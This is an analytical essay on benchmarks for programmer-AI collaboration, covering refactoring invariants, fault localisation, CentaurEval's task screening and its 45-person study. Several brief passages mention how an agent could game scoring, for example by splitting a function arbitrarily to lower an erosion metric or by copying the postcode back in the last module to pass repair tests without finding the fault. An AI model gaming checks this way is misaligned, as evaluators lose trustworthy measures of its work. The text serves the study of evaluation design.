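Here S is the restructuring check. An average would be misleading, because unchanged code would score 75%. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect on 20 long programming tasks in *LongCLI-Bench*. The agent that completed the least new work also broke existing features the least, which they suggest was because it changed less.

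The table gives the results to expect if the example works as intended.

| Condition | Restructuring check | Invariant tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code, as a control | Fails | All pass | Fails |
| AI alone | Passes | At least one usually fails | Usually fails |
| Human alone | Often unfinished when time runs out | Pass on any finished code | Depends on the time limit |
| Team | Passes | Pass if the person mentions all three | Usually passes |
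| AI with full information | Passes | Pass | Usually passes |

A skilled programmer could merge two short functions unaided, so a real task would need a much larger module for the agent to be useful. It would probably need more invariants too. If a careful agent preserves each invariant 70% of the time, independently, it preserves all three 34% of the time. Getting that success rate below 5% would take nine such invariants, or three that the agent preserves only about 37% of the time each.

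The team might do worse than the agent with full information because neither partner raises the subject. The person may not think of the log field until they notice it is missing, and the agent may see no reason to ask. In the main example in *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on unwritten knowledge in software projects, the agent confidently submitted a well-formed program that failed every test, and nothing it could see suggested it should investigate further.

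### How agents refactor, with and without guidance

Agents already do a lot of refactoring in real projects. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits, or saved sets of changes, that coding agents made to Java projects. In 26.1% of them, the commit message contained a refactoring keyword and a detection tool found at least one refactoring operation, such as renaming a method. The keywords are a loose signal because they include common words such as "add" and "fix". The remaining commits contained 36.6% of all refactoring operations, so agents also restructure code while doing other jobs, when a supervisor may not be thinking about invariants.

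The agents' mix of refactoring operations resembled that of human programmers. Changes to the signatures of classes, methods or fields made up 52.4% of the agents' operations and, in an earlier study, 54.9% of people's. The agents' changes slightly reduced the size and complexity of classes but did not consistently remove design flaws. Horikawa and colleagues did not measure whether the programs still behaved as before.

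*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents always preserved invariants such as a rounding order or a log field. On its coding tasks, agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of cases, but they changed function signatures in fewer than 5% almost everywhere. They mostly preserved what other code visibly depends on, and code often doesn't show that anything depends on a rounding order or a log field.

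Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *RefactorBench*, tested how much the detail of the instructions matters. They wrote 100 tasks for nine popular Python projects. Each task needs changes to several files and comes with a vague, a standard and a detailed instruction. An agent using GPT-4 solved 12% with the vague instructions, 22% with the standard ones and 27% with the detailed ones. A developer who had the standard instructions and five minutes per task solved 87%.

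The detailed instructions named every file to edit, but the agent often failed to edit them. It solved no task that required changing more than six files, although the designers had checked that GPT-4o could make the core edits one at a time. The difficulty was therefore mostly in coordinating the edits. Later agents are much better at this, and in a later presentation of *RefactorBench*, Gautam, Garg and colleagues reported 76% for a custom agent with "reasoning oversight".

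The tests in *RefactorBench* examine the syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, to see whether the right parts have changed. They can confirm that the code was restructured, but not that the program still behaves correctly. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) checks both. Its 100 tasks come from large refactorings by human developers, which changed 92 files on average. Each task has a set of rules describing code patterns that should appear or disappear. A submission's score is the share of these rules it satisfies, or zero if the project's tests show a major regression. Unchanged code satisfies none of the rules, so it also scores zero.

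GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% on these tasks when given a detailed description and 7.9% when told only which area to improve. Writing a plan first raised the lower score to 15.1%. When another model, which had the full description, picked the best of several plans, the score reached 20.6%.

Of the refactoring results, these come closest to showing how much a person's knowledge helps, but they also penalise differences of taste. The short instruction left out what the developers had chosen to restructure, and Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice might have been just as good. Unwritten invariants avoid this problem because charging a customer twice is wrong however elegant the new code is.

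Large refactorings are hard even with full information. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had experts rewrite the descriptions of 170 refactorings to state what should change and which invariants must hold. The best of the models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, resolved 41.2%. Failed attempts typically changed too few files. The restructuring in a task like the payment example should therefore be small enough for an agent to succeed once it knows the invariants. Otherwise the agent could fail even with the person's information, and the task would not show how much that information helps.

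The descriptions that the experts replaced would be useful for testing human-AI teams. Many were as short as "refactor auth module" or referred to internal matters that an agent couldn't look up. A collaborative version of the benchmark could keep these descriptions and give the missing context to a person.

### Measuring whether the structure improved

Checking that the old functions are gone doesn't show that the new code is better, and neither do ordinary tests. In *SmellBench* (2026), another refactoring benchmark, most models passed over 80% of the test cases, so the tests alone couldn't separate good refactoring from bad. *SWE Atlas* (2026) supplements its tests with a rubric averaging 17 items per refactoring task, and a submission must meet all the mandatory items.

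Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, use a formula instead. They give each function f a "mass" based on its cyclomatic complexity CC, which counts the independent paths through it, and its number of lines of code, SLOC:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

"Structural erosion" is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. If one function has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, its mass is 200. If the program's nine other functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, they add 20 each, and the program's erosion is 200/380, or 53%. An agent could lower the score by cutting the big function into arbitrary pieces, so the score works better alongside human judgement than as a replacement for it.

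The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent receives a new requirement and has to extend its own earlier code without seeing the tests or their results. The code must also still pass the tests from earlier steps. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps, or 28.1% when tests from earlier steps did not count. The difference includes both old failures it never fixed and features it broke later. Erosion rose in 77% of runs. Prompts asking for better code lowered the starting level of erosion, but the code then got worse just as fast.

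A person might slow that decline by noticing early that a design won't support later requirements. *SlopCodeBench* doesn't test this, since its agents work alone, but its tasks would suit such an experiment because the person could know the later requirements in advance.

### Failure localisation and its usual scores

Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), divide debugging into finding the faulty code, understanding why it fails and correcting it. Many tools for finding faulty code produce a ranked list of suspicious files, functions or statements. Researchers usually score such a list by top-n accuracy, which is the share of faults for which a faulty entry appears among the first n, or by the number of entries a programmer has to inspect to reach a faulty one. If a tool ranks three faults at positions 1, 4 and 12, its top-1 accuracy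 is 33%, its top-5 accuracy is 67%, and a programmer inspects 5.7 entries on average.

Tarantula, the technique in Parnin and Orso's study, compares the statements that run in failing and passing tests. If f(s) of the F failing tests and p(s) of the P passing tests run statement s, its score is:

$$\text{suspiciousness}(s)=\frac{f(s)/F}{f(s)/F+p(s)/P}$$

A statement that runs in every failing test and in half of the passing ones scores 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The method requires failing runs, so an agent that cannot make the program fail cannot use it.

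### A constructed example: one fault in 64 modules

In this invented example, a warehouse program passes each delivery address through 64 modules in a fixed order before printing a label. At one site, some labels have the wrong postcode. The fault depends on that site's scanner, so the agent's copy of the program prints every label correctly. A person at the site can scan a parcel and look at the address after any module. Exactly one module is at fault, and no later module corrects the postcode.

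The agent's best first question is whether the postcode is still right after module 32. If it is, the fault lies in modules 33 to 64, and if not, in modules 1 to 32. Each answer halves the number of possible modules, so six yes/no observations are enough (log₂ 64 = 6). An agent that asked about one module at a time would need about 32 on average. One that guessed without asking would be right 1 time in 64, or 1.6%.

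Ten different random guesses would include the right module 16% of the time, and a random list of five would get credit under top-5 scoring 7.8% of the time. The evaluator should therefore accept only one answer, or use at least 200 modules so that ten guesses succeed at most 5% of the time.

Six observations are enough only if the person's answers are reliable. If the fault is intermittent and each answer is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time. Making each observation three times and taking the majority raises that to 84%, but takes 18 observations. A good agent would notice the problem and ask for repeats, a skill that a single-agent test cannot measure.

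The evaluator would record the module that the agent names and the number of observations, and would score the repair separately with hidden tests. A team may find the right module but write a bad fix, or pass the repair tests without finding the fault, for example by copying the original postcode back onto the label in module 64. In Parnin and Orso's study, a wrong setting made square blocks rise in a game of Tetris, and several participants similarly changed the rotation code to stop this but left the setting as it was.

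In the AI-alone condition, the agent should name the right module about 1.6% of the time. The human-alone result depends on the person. A programmer at the site could carry out the same search unaided, while a warehouse worker who can't read code would need the agent to choose where to look and write the repair. In the full-information condition, the evaluator can give the agent a record of the address after every module in a failing run, so the agent can read off where the postcode changes. If the agent succeeds with the record but fails when working with the person, it asked poor questions or the person answered them badly.

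### What programmers do with a list of suspects

Top-n accuracy and the number of places inspected are useful to programmers only if they work down the list and recognise the fault when they reach it. Parnin and Orso tested whether programmers do this with 34 graduate students, who tried to fix one fault in Tetris and another in NanoXML, a library that reads XML files. Some had Tarantula's ranked list, and others had only ordinary debugging tools.

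The list helped only the strongest students, and only on the easier fault. Among the ten people in the main experiment who solved both tasks, those with the list took just under 9 minutes on average to fix the Tetris fault, and those without it took 14.5 minutes. The list made no significant difference on NanoXML.

In a follow-up with ten participants, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris statement from 7th to 35th place and the NanoXML one from 83rd to 16th in half of the conditions. Neither change had a significant effect on speed. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but rank may matter little because participants jumped around the list, following their own ideas about the cause, as seen in the logs from the main experiment. Of the ten who clicked on the faulty statement, only one then stopped using the tool. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

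The programs had fewer than 5,000 lines each, and all the participants were students. In a later study with 17 debugging tasks, Xie and colleagues found that a tool of this kind could even weaken programmers' ability to detect faults. In a human-AI benchmark, then, a correct location may be of little use to a person who doesn't understand it. The agent in the warehouse example should be able to name module 41 and explain why it is at fault.

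*Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Enlighten, which starts from a failing test and uses the developer's feedback to narrow the search for the fault. The warehouse example divides the work similarly, but its agent has no failing test to start from and depends on the person for every observation.

### Graded hints about failures

Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, varied how much a model learns about a failure before trying to repair it. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, contains 440 incorrect programs of 15 to 80 lines from a programming-contest site. The model first attempts a repair without help. If hidden tests still fail, a second model writes a hint at one of six levels:

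1. the symptom
2. the kind of input that triggers it
3. the information that the program fails to track
4. the location of the fault
5. the missing condition or idea
6. the direction that a repair should take

Hints start at the first level and become more specific if the model stays stuck. The benchmark rejects any hint that reveals information from a higher level. The same check would be useful for answers from a real or simulated person.

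Qwen3 Coder 30B repaired 35.9% of the programs before any hints. With the same number of extra turns but no hints it reached 57.7%, and with hints it reached 90.9%. Hints therefore account for 33 of the 55 percentage points it gained, and repeated attempts for the other 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained more from repeated attempts (25 points) than from hints (17 points). Comparing a single attempt with a long conversation would wrongly attribute the whole gain to the partner.

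These results don't show how much knowing a fault's location helps. A model gets more specific hints only after weaker ones have failed, so the failures that reach the fourth level tend to be harder. Evaluators could measure the value of each level by assigning levels at random. The hints come from a model that has a correct version of the program. They save the repairing model some work, but that model could in principle discover the same facts by testing the program on inputs it chooses itself.

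### Both families are still proposals

None of these coding benchmarks makes a person necessary. *CentaurEval* includes old, tangled code as an obstacle, but its participants had no unwritten rules to pass on. *LongCLI-Bench* comes close in another way. It includes refactoring tasks, and its designers tried having a person give the agent a plan in advance, answer up to three requests for guidance during the work, or do both.

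Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16.7% of the tasks alone and 61.7% with both kinds of help. But it passed 55.0% without a person when it could use test results to correct its work over several rounds. With only 20 tasks, the difference between 55.0% and 61.7% is little more than one task. GPT-5.3-Codex gained slightly more from people, passing 40.0% with self-correction and 50.0% with both kinds of help. Feng and colleagues do not report refactoring separately, and the agents' written requirements already stated the goals in full.

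The necessary parts therefore exist in separate benchmarks: hidden tests of old behaviour, rules that detect restructuring, and controlled hints about failures. But refactoring under unwritten invariants and localising failures through a person's observations are still only proposals for tasks that require collaboration, and no results from real teams show that they work.

### How the person's information can leak

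Either kind of task stops requiring collaboration if the agent can find the facts the person is meant to supply in the files it receives. For refactoring, the main risk is that the existing code already contains them. The old payment functions round each item, reuse the identifier and write the log field, so an agent that hasn't been told about the finance team can still pass by carefully preserving everything. The unwritten rules in *PRAXIS* are harder to recover because they don't appear in the requirement, the function signature or the source code of the function's dependencies.

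A designer could make this blanket caution fail by also asking the agent to remove log fields that nobody uses. Suppose the payment module writes eight unusual log fields, other teams read three of them, and hidden tests check that only those three remain. If the code gives no clue about which fields are used, a guess succeeds 1 time in 256, so the agent would have to ask. This is no longer pure refactoring, since the task deliberately changes what the program writes.

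The log field is also the only one of the three original invariants that general knowledge doesn't help with. Rounding rules and safe retries are familiar concerns in payment software, so a capable agent may well protect both without being told.

Localisation tasks can leak less of the answer through the code, if the fault isn't visible there. If module 41 contains an obvious mistake, a strong agent will find it by reading, and the 1-in-64 limit no longer applies. To prevent this, the designer could make each module depend on a different scanner setting and choose one setting at random to be wrong at the site. The agent's files would then be identical whichever module was at fault, and memorising an earlier answer wouldn't help. This method works for refactoring only when the invariant is arbitrary, such as which log fields another team reads, because the designer can't randomise a rule such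 as not charging customers twice.

Comments and project history can reveal the answer in both kinds of task. Examples are a comment explaining that finance reads `batch_ref` and an old commit called "stop double charges on retry". In localisation, the history can also show which module somebody changed just before the failure began. Thillen and colleagues remove the commit history and network access from the agent's environment so that it can't find the human solution, and both kinds of collaborative task would need the same precaution. Removing comments is also easy, though it makes the code less like a real project.

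Logs reveal more of the answer in localisation than in refactoring. A sample log from the payment module shows that `batch_ref` exists, but not that anybody needs it. An error log from the warehouse might include the faulty module's name. Even a description of the symptom can narrow the search. Parnin and Orso's participants, for example, used words such as "rotation" and "square" to pick out relevant statements. A module called `format_postcode` would be an immediate suspect, so the designer needs a symptom that any of the 64 modules could plausibly cause.

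Tests can also contain information about the fault. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that automatic repair tools produced fewer correct patches, and took longer, with tests from users than with tests from developers. A developer who writes a test after diagnosing a fault may build the diagnosis into it. Giving that test to the agent would give it part of what the person is supposed to contribute.

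Hidden test results also leak the missing facts if the agent receives them between attempts. The self-correction scores in *LongCLI-Bench* show how much agents can gain from this kind of feedback. Evaluators who want the person to be the only source of those facts should withhold all hidden test results until the final submission.

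## How CentaurEval builds and screens its tasks

Refactoring under unwritten invariants is still only a proposal, but *CentaurEval* is a finished set of tasks that programmers and agents have attempted both separately and together. Luo, Ni and colleagues described the first version in *HAI-Eval* (December 2025) and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the name *CentaurEval*.

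CentaurEval has 45 templates, each a programming problem with details that can vary. They cover three jobs (software engineer, machine-learning engineer and data scientist) at three levels of difficulty. Filling in a template's details produces an instance, the task that a person or agent receives. All agents work on the same 450 instances, ten from each template, while people get newly generated ones.

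### Obstacles for the agent and for the person

Each template starts from a fairly ordinary algorithmic problem. Luo and colleagues then add obstacles that should prevent an agent from turning the description straight into a list of steps. They chose four that are common in software work:

- **Underspecified requirements.** The description leaves something open, such as what "optimize for accuracy" should mean for the data at hand.
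- **Diagrams.** Some of the logic is in a chart of the program's parts or of the links between records in a database.
- **Legacy code.** The solver has to work with old code that has little documentation.
- **Business rules.** The solution must respect constraints that come from the client's line of work.

A task based on the puzzle game Clickomania combines two of these obstacles. The program has to remove matching pairs from a grid; the remaining pieces then fall and may form new pairs. It has to be fast, but it doesn't need to find the best sequence of moves. The written instructions are deliberately vague about what happens when a column empties, and refer the solver to a "legacy prototype" for how gravity works. Only the prototype's code shows that an empty column makes the grid close up sideways.

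The prototype can also mislead solvers, because it tries sequences of moves by brute force, which is far too slow for the hidden tests. A solver has to copy its rules but use a faster method. None of this information is private, though, so an agent that read the code carefully enough could find the missing rule without asking anyone.

Templates also contain material meant to slow down people who work without AI. Some of it is repetitive, such as standard set-up code, scripts for reading data and long configuration files. The rest consists of unfamiliar algorithms and interfaces that are useful in industry but that degree courses don't usually cover.

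### From template to graded task

An agent running GPT-4.1 creates the instances with four tools. One sets the numbers that affect difficulty, another picks software versions from an approved list, a third generates a setting, such as a company and a job role, and the fourth names the functions and variables. For a template about upgrading a network, the first tool can set 10 to 30 nodes, 1.2 to 2.5 connections per node, and an upgrade budget of 3 to 10. In the worked example, it returns 23 nodes, 42 connections and a budget of 7.

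Fixed rules and ranges keep the numbers comparable across instances, but the wording is harder to control. GPT-4.1 wraps the finished problem in its scenario and adds what Luo and colleagues call "surface-level ambiguity", so one instance could be harder to interpret than another from the same template. People and agents work on different instances, so comparing their scores assumes that the generator keeps the ambiguity about as constant as the number of nodes.

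The solver receives instructions in a README file, some starter code and a few visible tests. A separate script runs hidden tests, which check both the answers and the program's efficiency.

One published task is to compute the "Prime Impact Aggregate" of every "cohort" of transactions. This means that for each run of k consecutive values, the program finds the x most frequent values and adds up all their occurrences. If two values are equally frequent, the larger one takes priority. For the run 2, 2, 5, 5, 9 with x = 1, the values 2 and 5 tie, so the program uses 5 and the answer is 5 + 5 = 10. The grader compares the submitted program's answers with those of a simple, slow solution, then times the program on a large dataset. A correct program fails if it is no faster than the simple solution.

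Computers differ in speed, so the benchmark first runs an efficient and an inefficient reference solution on the same machine as the submission and sets its time and memory limits from the results. A submission gets an "overall pass" only if it passes every correctness and efficiency check. The "partial pass" score is the share of checks passed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing speed and memory measurements to pass or fail makes the results harder to interpret.

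When an agent works alone, a program gives it the README through the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and sends back the logs from its test runs. The program retries automatically up to 25 times, until the visible tests pass or time runs out. A single attempt in *CentaurEval* can therefore include many rounds of correction, but the agent never receives the results of the hidden tests.

### One pass in twenty

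Luo and colleagues kept a template only if agents working alone nearly always failed it. They required that Claude Sonnet 4, their base model, pass at most one of 20 instances of the template, and that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each pass at most one of ten.

This rule is less strict than it looks. If a model's true chance of solving an instance is p, and the attempts are independent, the template survives the 20-instance screen with probability

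$$(1-p)^{20} + 20p(1-p)^{19}$$

The first term is the chance of no passes and the second is the chance of exactly one. A template that Claude Sonnet 4 solves 10% of the time survives with probability 0.122 + 0.270, or 39%. The same calculation with ten attempts gives the chance of surviving each of the other screens. The figures in the last column below hold if all three models have the same solve rate and fail independently.

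| True solve rate | Survives 20 attempts | Survives 10 attempts | Survives all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 91% | 61% |
| 10% | 39% | 74% | 21% |
| 20% | 7% | 38% | 1% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 15% | Under 0.1% |

The screen reliably removes templates that agents solve 30% of the time, but it can let through a fair number that they solve 10% of the time. At a 10% solve rate, an agent given ten attempts has a 65% chance of passing at least once.

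The accepted templates were much harder for the models than the rule required. Claude Sonnet 4 passed about 3 of its 900 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1 of 450. GPT-4.1 passed none, even though it had written the instances. If Claude's true solve rate had been 10% on all 45 templates, about 31 of them should have been accepted with exactly one pass, but only three were. The lenient cut-off therefore probably let in few templates that these three models could solve.

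### How selection lowers the AI's score

Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, passed three of the 450 fixed instances (0.67%). Luo and colleagues had already used the same model, in the same software, to choose the templates, and they kept only those on which it scored low. The final test therefore mostly repeats the screen, but they conclude from it that current models "hit a wall of higher-order reasoning".

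The same problem affects Luo and colleagues' argument about difficulty. Claude passed two of the 150 easy instances, one of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Because harder algorithms made so little difference, they take these low scores as a sign that the agents mainly have trouble understanding requirements. However, they applied the same cut-off to easy and hard templates, which would produce uniformly low scores whatever the cause.

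Two of the five models CentaurEval tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, played no part in choosing the templates. Both scored zero on a single attempt. This evidence is cleaner but not very informative, because both models are older than those used for screening. A strong model released after the screening would be a better test.

Luo and colleagues also do not report how many candidate templates the screen rejected. If it rejected few, the four obstacles reliably made tasks too hard for these models, but if it rejected most, the remaining tasks could be ones that happened to be hard for some other reason. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 command-line tasks, also uses agent runs to judge difficulty, but its creators send easy candidates back for extra work and validate them again. Like CentaurEval's screen, this procedure selects for difficulty, and a difficult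 task does not necessarily need a person.

One published *CentaurEval* example may well be hard for another reason. Each node in a network has a letter, and the program must find the longest palindrome spelled by a path that visits no node twice. The performance tests use networks of up to several hundred nodes. If every node had the same letter, every path would spell a palindrome, so the task includes finding the longest path in a network, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of that problem in polynomial time. The task is practical only if the networks in the hidden tests are of an easier kind, and an agent may fail it for reasons a human collaborator could not help with.

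The screen ran without human help, so agents sometimes failed because of procedural faults, such as running a command in the wrong environment or trying to use an occupied network port, rather than poor reasoning. When a researcher fixed only such faults, Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate on the 450 instances rose from 0.67% to 2.89% (from 3 passes to 13), and the share of individual checks it passed rose from 19% to 30%.

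The software around a model can also change its score a good deal. On CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44.44% with one agent program and 28.89% with another, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*, a results page of the HAL leaderboard. *CentaurEval* tested every model through Copilot, so its screen shows which tasks a particular model failed when run in that program.

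### What the expert reviewers checked

Two experts also reviewed the tasks, separately from the screening on models. Each had more than three years' experience in software engineering and AI, or an equivalent academic record. For each template, they first read three instances and tried to solve them. If all three were acceptable, they read seven more and tried to solve two of those, chosen at random. If a template failed at any point, it was revised and reviewed again from the start.

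This is evidence that the tasks can be solved, which agents' failures alone cannot provide. Of the 45 templates submitted, 40 passed both stages the first time. Three needed one revision, and the experts rejected the other two, which Luo and colleagues replaced.

The experts gave each instance a pass or fail on four criteria: clear requirements, working starter code, consistent difficulty and a need for collaboration. Luo and colleagues measured how well the two agreed on 90 instances, using Cohen's kappa:

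$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of instances on which the experts agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If each expert passed 80% of the instances, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and would need to agree on about 97% of instances to reach a kappa of 0.91. The kappa values were 1.00 for the starter code, 0.97 for difficulty, 0.93 for clarity and 0.91 for the need for collaboration.

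These values are very high, but they show only that the experts applied the criteria in the same way. To judge whether a task needed collaboration, the experts had to decide whether it required interpretation and whether it involved constraints that a solver couldn't infer by "pattern-matching". Many single-agent tasks also require interpretation, so two experts could agree that a task requires it without knowing whether an agent could do it.

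The two criteria are also in tension. Each instance had to be clear, with an unambiguous objective and all the necessary background, assumptions and constraints stated. It also had to require collaboration, which meant calling for the interpretation of "ambiguous or complex requirements".

They can be compatible if the objective is clear but the details are complex or scattered over several files, as in Clickomania, where the missing rule is in the prototype. But if the files contain everything necessary, the person contributes only a better reading of them. The experts' clarity criterion therefore tends to exclude tasks in which the person knows something the agent cannot find out.

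### A need for a person, or a reading obstacle?

In an appendix, Luo and colleagues summarize several tasks instead of giving the full instructions. They say that the original wording is "more verbose to make it hard for LLM parsing", and that this makes cooperation between people and language models necessary.

One of the summarised easy-level tasks is to count the numbers from 0 to n that are palindromes in binary, such as 5, which is 101. Since n can be as large as a billion, checking every number takes too long. A program can instead count or build the palindromes directly, because the first half of each determines the second half, and there are only about 63,000 up to a billion. The starter code contains a function that checks whether a single number is a palindrome, which is mainly useful for the slow method.

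LeetCode's *Count Binary Palindromic Numbers*, on a public site for practising programming, sets the same problem in a few plain sentences, with n up to 10¹⁵. Doocs' *Count Binary Palindromic Numbers* lists it as "Hard" and as the fourth question in a weekly contest, but the difficulty is in finding a fast algorithm. The summary in the *CentaurEval* appendix has no diagrams, business rules or unstated requirements, and it requires no knowledge of a particular company.

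If an agent fails this task because the instructions are long, a person can help by working out what they mean and restating them briefly. This is real help, but another model might be able to provide it, as might the same model if prompted to summarise the README before writing any code. If editing the instructions would remove the need for help, that need is a weak reason to say the task requires a person.

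One reasonable defence of the design is that real specifications are often long and badly organised, and finding the actual problem in one is a valuable skill. Participants rated the tasks 4.07 out of 5 for reflecting real-world challenges. The study's logs also include failures that involve more than reading. In one pattern, an agent given the vague goal of optimising for accuracy chose a default loss function, the formula that a model learns to minimise, and kept it despite poor results without checking whether it had understood the goal. In Clickomania, an agent copied the slow prototype. A shorter README might have helped it find the rule about empty columns, but it would still have had to recognise that the prototype's method was unsuitable.

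Verbose wording is therefore the weakest of the obstacles, and misleading code is probably one of the stronger ones. Luo and colleagues report results by job and by difficulty but not by obstacle, so how much each obstacle contributes is unknown. These documents are also verbose in order to hinder language models, unlike many real documents, which are verbose by accident. Such wording may be hard for one year's models but have little effect on the next year's.

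A fairly easy experiment would distinguish between the two explanations: give the same agents the same instances, but with the short summaries in place of the long READMEs. For these tasks, that would come close to the missing full-information condition, and the designers have already written some of the text. If the agents passed most of the tasks, the wording was the main obstacle. Continued failure would mean that they couldn't choose a good approach or that the tests were unreasonable.

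Liu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *RealCLI*. Each task has one version that gives the agent the complete specification at the start and one in which a scripted user supplies the information in stages, corrects the agent and sometimes changes the requirements. Both versions check the final result in the same way. Across 33 combinations of models and agent programs, overall pass rates were about the same in the two versions, so the way the agents received the information can't be the main reason they failed. *RealCLI* has no version in which the agent gets only the opening request and has nobody to ask, so it can't show that the user was necessary. But with its full-specification runs, it can separate difficulty with the task itself from difficulty with the conversation, which *CentaurEval* cannot do.

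### When a better model arrives

Luo and colleagues tested the models that Copilot's agent mode supported on 26 July 2025. They warn that a static benchmark would quickly become outdated because models are improving so fast. In their maintenance plan, they promised new evaluations every quarter, starting at the end of 2025, with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first round.

The plan also has a rule for retiring templates. Anyone who wants to replace one must show that a new model solves more than 10% of ten freshly generated instances, which means at least two. By the same arithmetic, a template that the model solves half the time would meet this condition in 99% of tests, compared with 62% for one it solves 20% of the time and 26% for one it solves 10% of the time. A single round of testing would therefore identify nearly all the templates that had become easy, but would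 miss many that agents had only begun to solve.

Each replacement must pass the original screen, so there is always something left for the person to do and the benchmark stays useful for studying teams. But the score for AI alone should therefore stay near zero however much the models improve, and someone who looked only at that score across several versions could conclude that agents had made no progress. Counting the templates that must be retired because of each new model would measure progress better, and would also show which obstacles last longest.

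No one appears to have published a rerun on a 2026 model. The ICML version still reports the July 2025 results, so the evidence that these 45 templates need a person applies to agents that were about a year old by the time of the conference.

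## The CentaurEval experiment with 45 programmers

Agents working alone nearly always failed the tasks during screening. To test whether a person and an agent would do better together, Luo and colleagues recruited 45 students and recent graduates in computing. Each attempted four tasks, two alone and two with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4. Participants passed 18.89% of their tasks alone and 31.11% with Copilot, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed 0.67% without a person.

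### Design

The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and advertisements on university forums. They looked for people who had programmed for at least two years and had used an AI coding assistant at least three times a week over the past month. They assigned 15 people to each of the benchmark's three jobs (software engineer, machine-learning engineer and data scientist) and paid each participant about $40 for completing the study.

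Participants did two tasks in one session and two more a day later, with up to 60 minutes for each. The order of the conditions varied between people so that practice and tiredness would not always favour the same condition. Luo and colleagues assigned the tasks with a Latin square, a grid that made every problem appear equally often in both conditions, with a different person attempting it each time. This produced 90 unaided attempts and 90 team attempts, two of each per template.

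Everyone worked in the same browser-based editor, which included Copilot only in the team condition. The researchers kept activity logs and made spot checks, but a participant who opened a chatbot in another window would have been hard to catch. Such cheating would have raised the unaided scores and made Copilot look less useful than it was.

In the two AI-only conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the benchmark's 450 fixed instances. The researcher who fixed procedural faults in one of them could make only five kinds of technical repair:

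- rerunning a command in the right software environment
- installing a missing library, if the project's list of required libraries already named it
- correcting the permissions on a file or folder
- moving a service to a free network port
- setting a missing environment variable, such as the location of the data

If the agent forgot to list a library, the researcher had to leave the program broken. The repaired runs are the better baseline for judging teams, because anyone using Copilot could fix such faults while working.

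### Pass rates by difficulty

| Tasks | AI alone | AI with technical repairs | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.33% | 4.00% | 36.67% | 43.33% |
| Medium | 0.67% | 2.67% | 13.33% | 26.67% |
| Hard | 0.00% | 2.00% | 6.67% | 23.33% |
| All | 0.67% | 2.89% | 18.89% | 31.11% |

At each level of difficulty, the human and team figures come from 30 attempts each. With Copilot, the number of passes rose from 11 to 13 on easy tasks, from 4 to 8 on medium ones and from 2 to 7 on hard ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration helps most on the hardest tasks. They may be right, but the gain on hard tasks exceeded the gain on easy ones by only three passes, or 10 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 30 points either way if the attempts were independent. They also describe the teams' performance as stable across difficulty levels, but the teams'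 pass rate fell from 43% on easy tasks to 23% on hard ones.

The gain was similar in all three jobs. Out of 30 attempts in each condition, software engineers went from 6 passes to 9, machine-learning engineers from 6 to 10 and data scientists from 5 to 9.

Claude Sonnet 4 did much better when measured by individual checks passed than by tasks fully solved. With technical repairs, it passed 30% of the checks, close to the 34% for people working alone, while teams passed 50%. On medium tasks, it passed slightly more checks than people did (29.2% against 27.5%), but people fully solved five times as many of those tasks. The agent often completed part of a task but hardly ever finished, which would make sense if it needed a person for only one or two decisions.

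### Completion times that don't add up

Luo and colleagues also report that teams were significantly faster, but their published times are hard to rely on. On easy tasks, people alone averaged 2,165 seconds and teams averaged 1,379. The averages were 2,889 and 2,377 seconds on medium tasks, and 3,306 and 2,814 seconds on hard ones.

The scoring rules count every failed attempt as 60 minutes, or 3,600 seconds. Teams failed 17 of their 30 easy attempts, so the failures alone should bring their average time on easy tasks to at least 2,040 seconds, but the reported average is 1,379. The reported unaided average on easy tasks is also too low, since the failures alone should bring it to at least 2,280 seconds. The researchers must have calculated these times differently.

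The breakdown by job gives a different result again. Team times average 2,590 seconds across the three jobs but 2,190 seconds across the three difficulty levels, even though both cover the same 90 attempts. Unaided times average 2,787 seconds in both breakdowns. Copilot therefore cut the average time by either 7% or 21%. If the easy-task figure for teams should have been 2,579 seconds instead of 1,379, the two team averages would match exactly, but teams would then have been slower than people alone on easy tasks.

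### Checking the statistics

In the main result, programmers passed 17 of 90 attempts alone and 28 of 90 when teamed with Copilot. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 12.1% to 28.2% for people alone and 22.5% to 41.3% for teams. These intervals overlap, which doesn't rule out a real difference. A standard test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if Copilot made no difference. This is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

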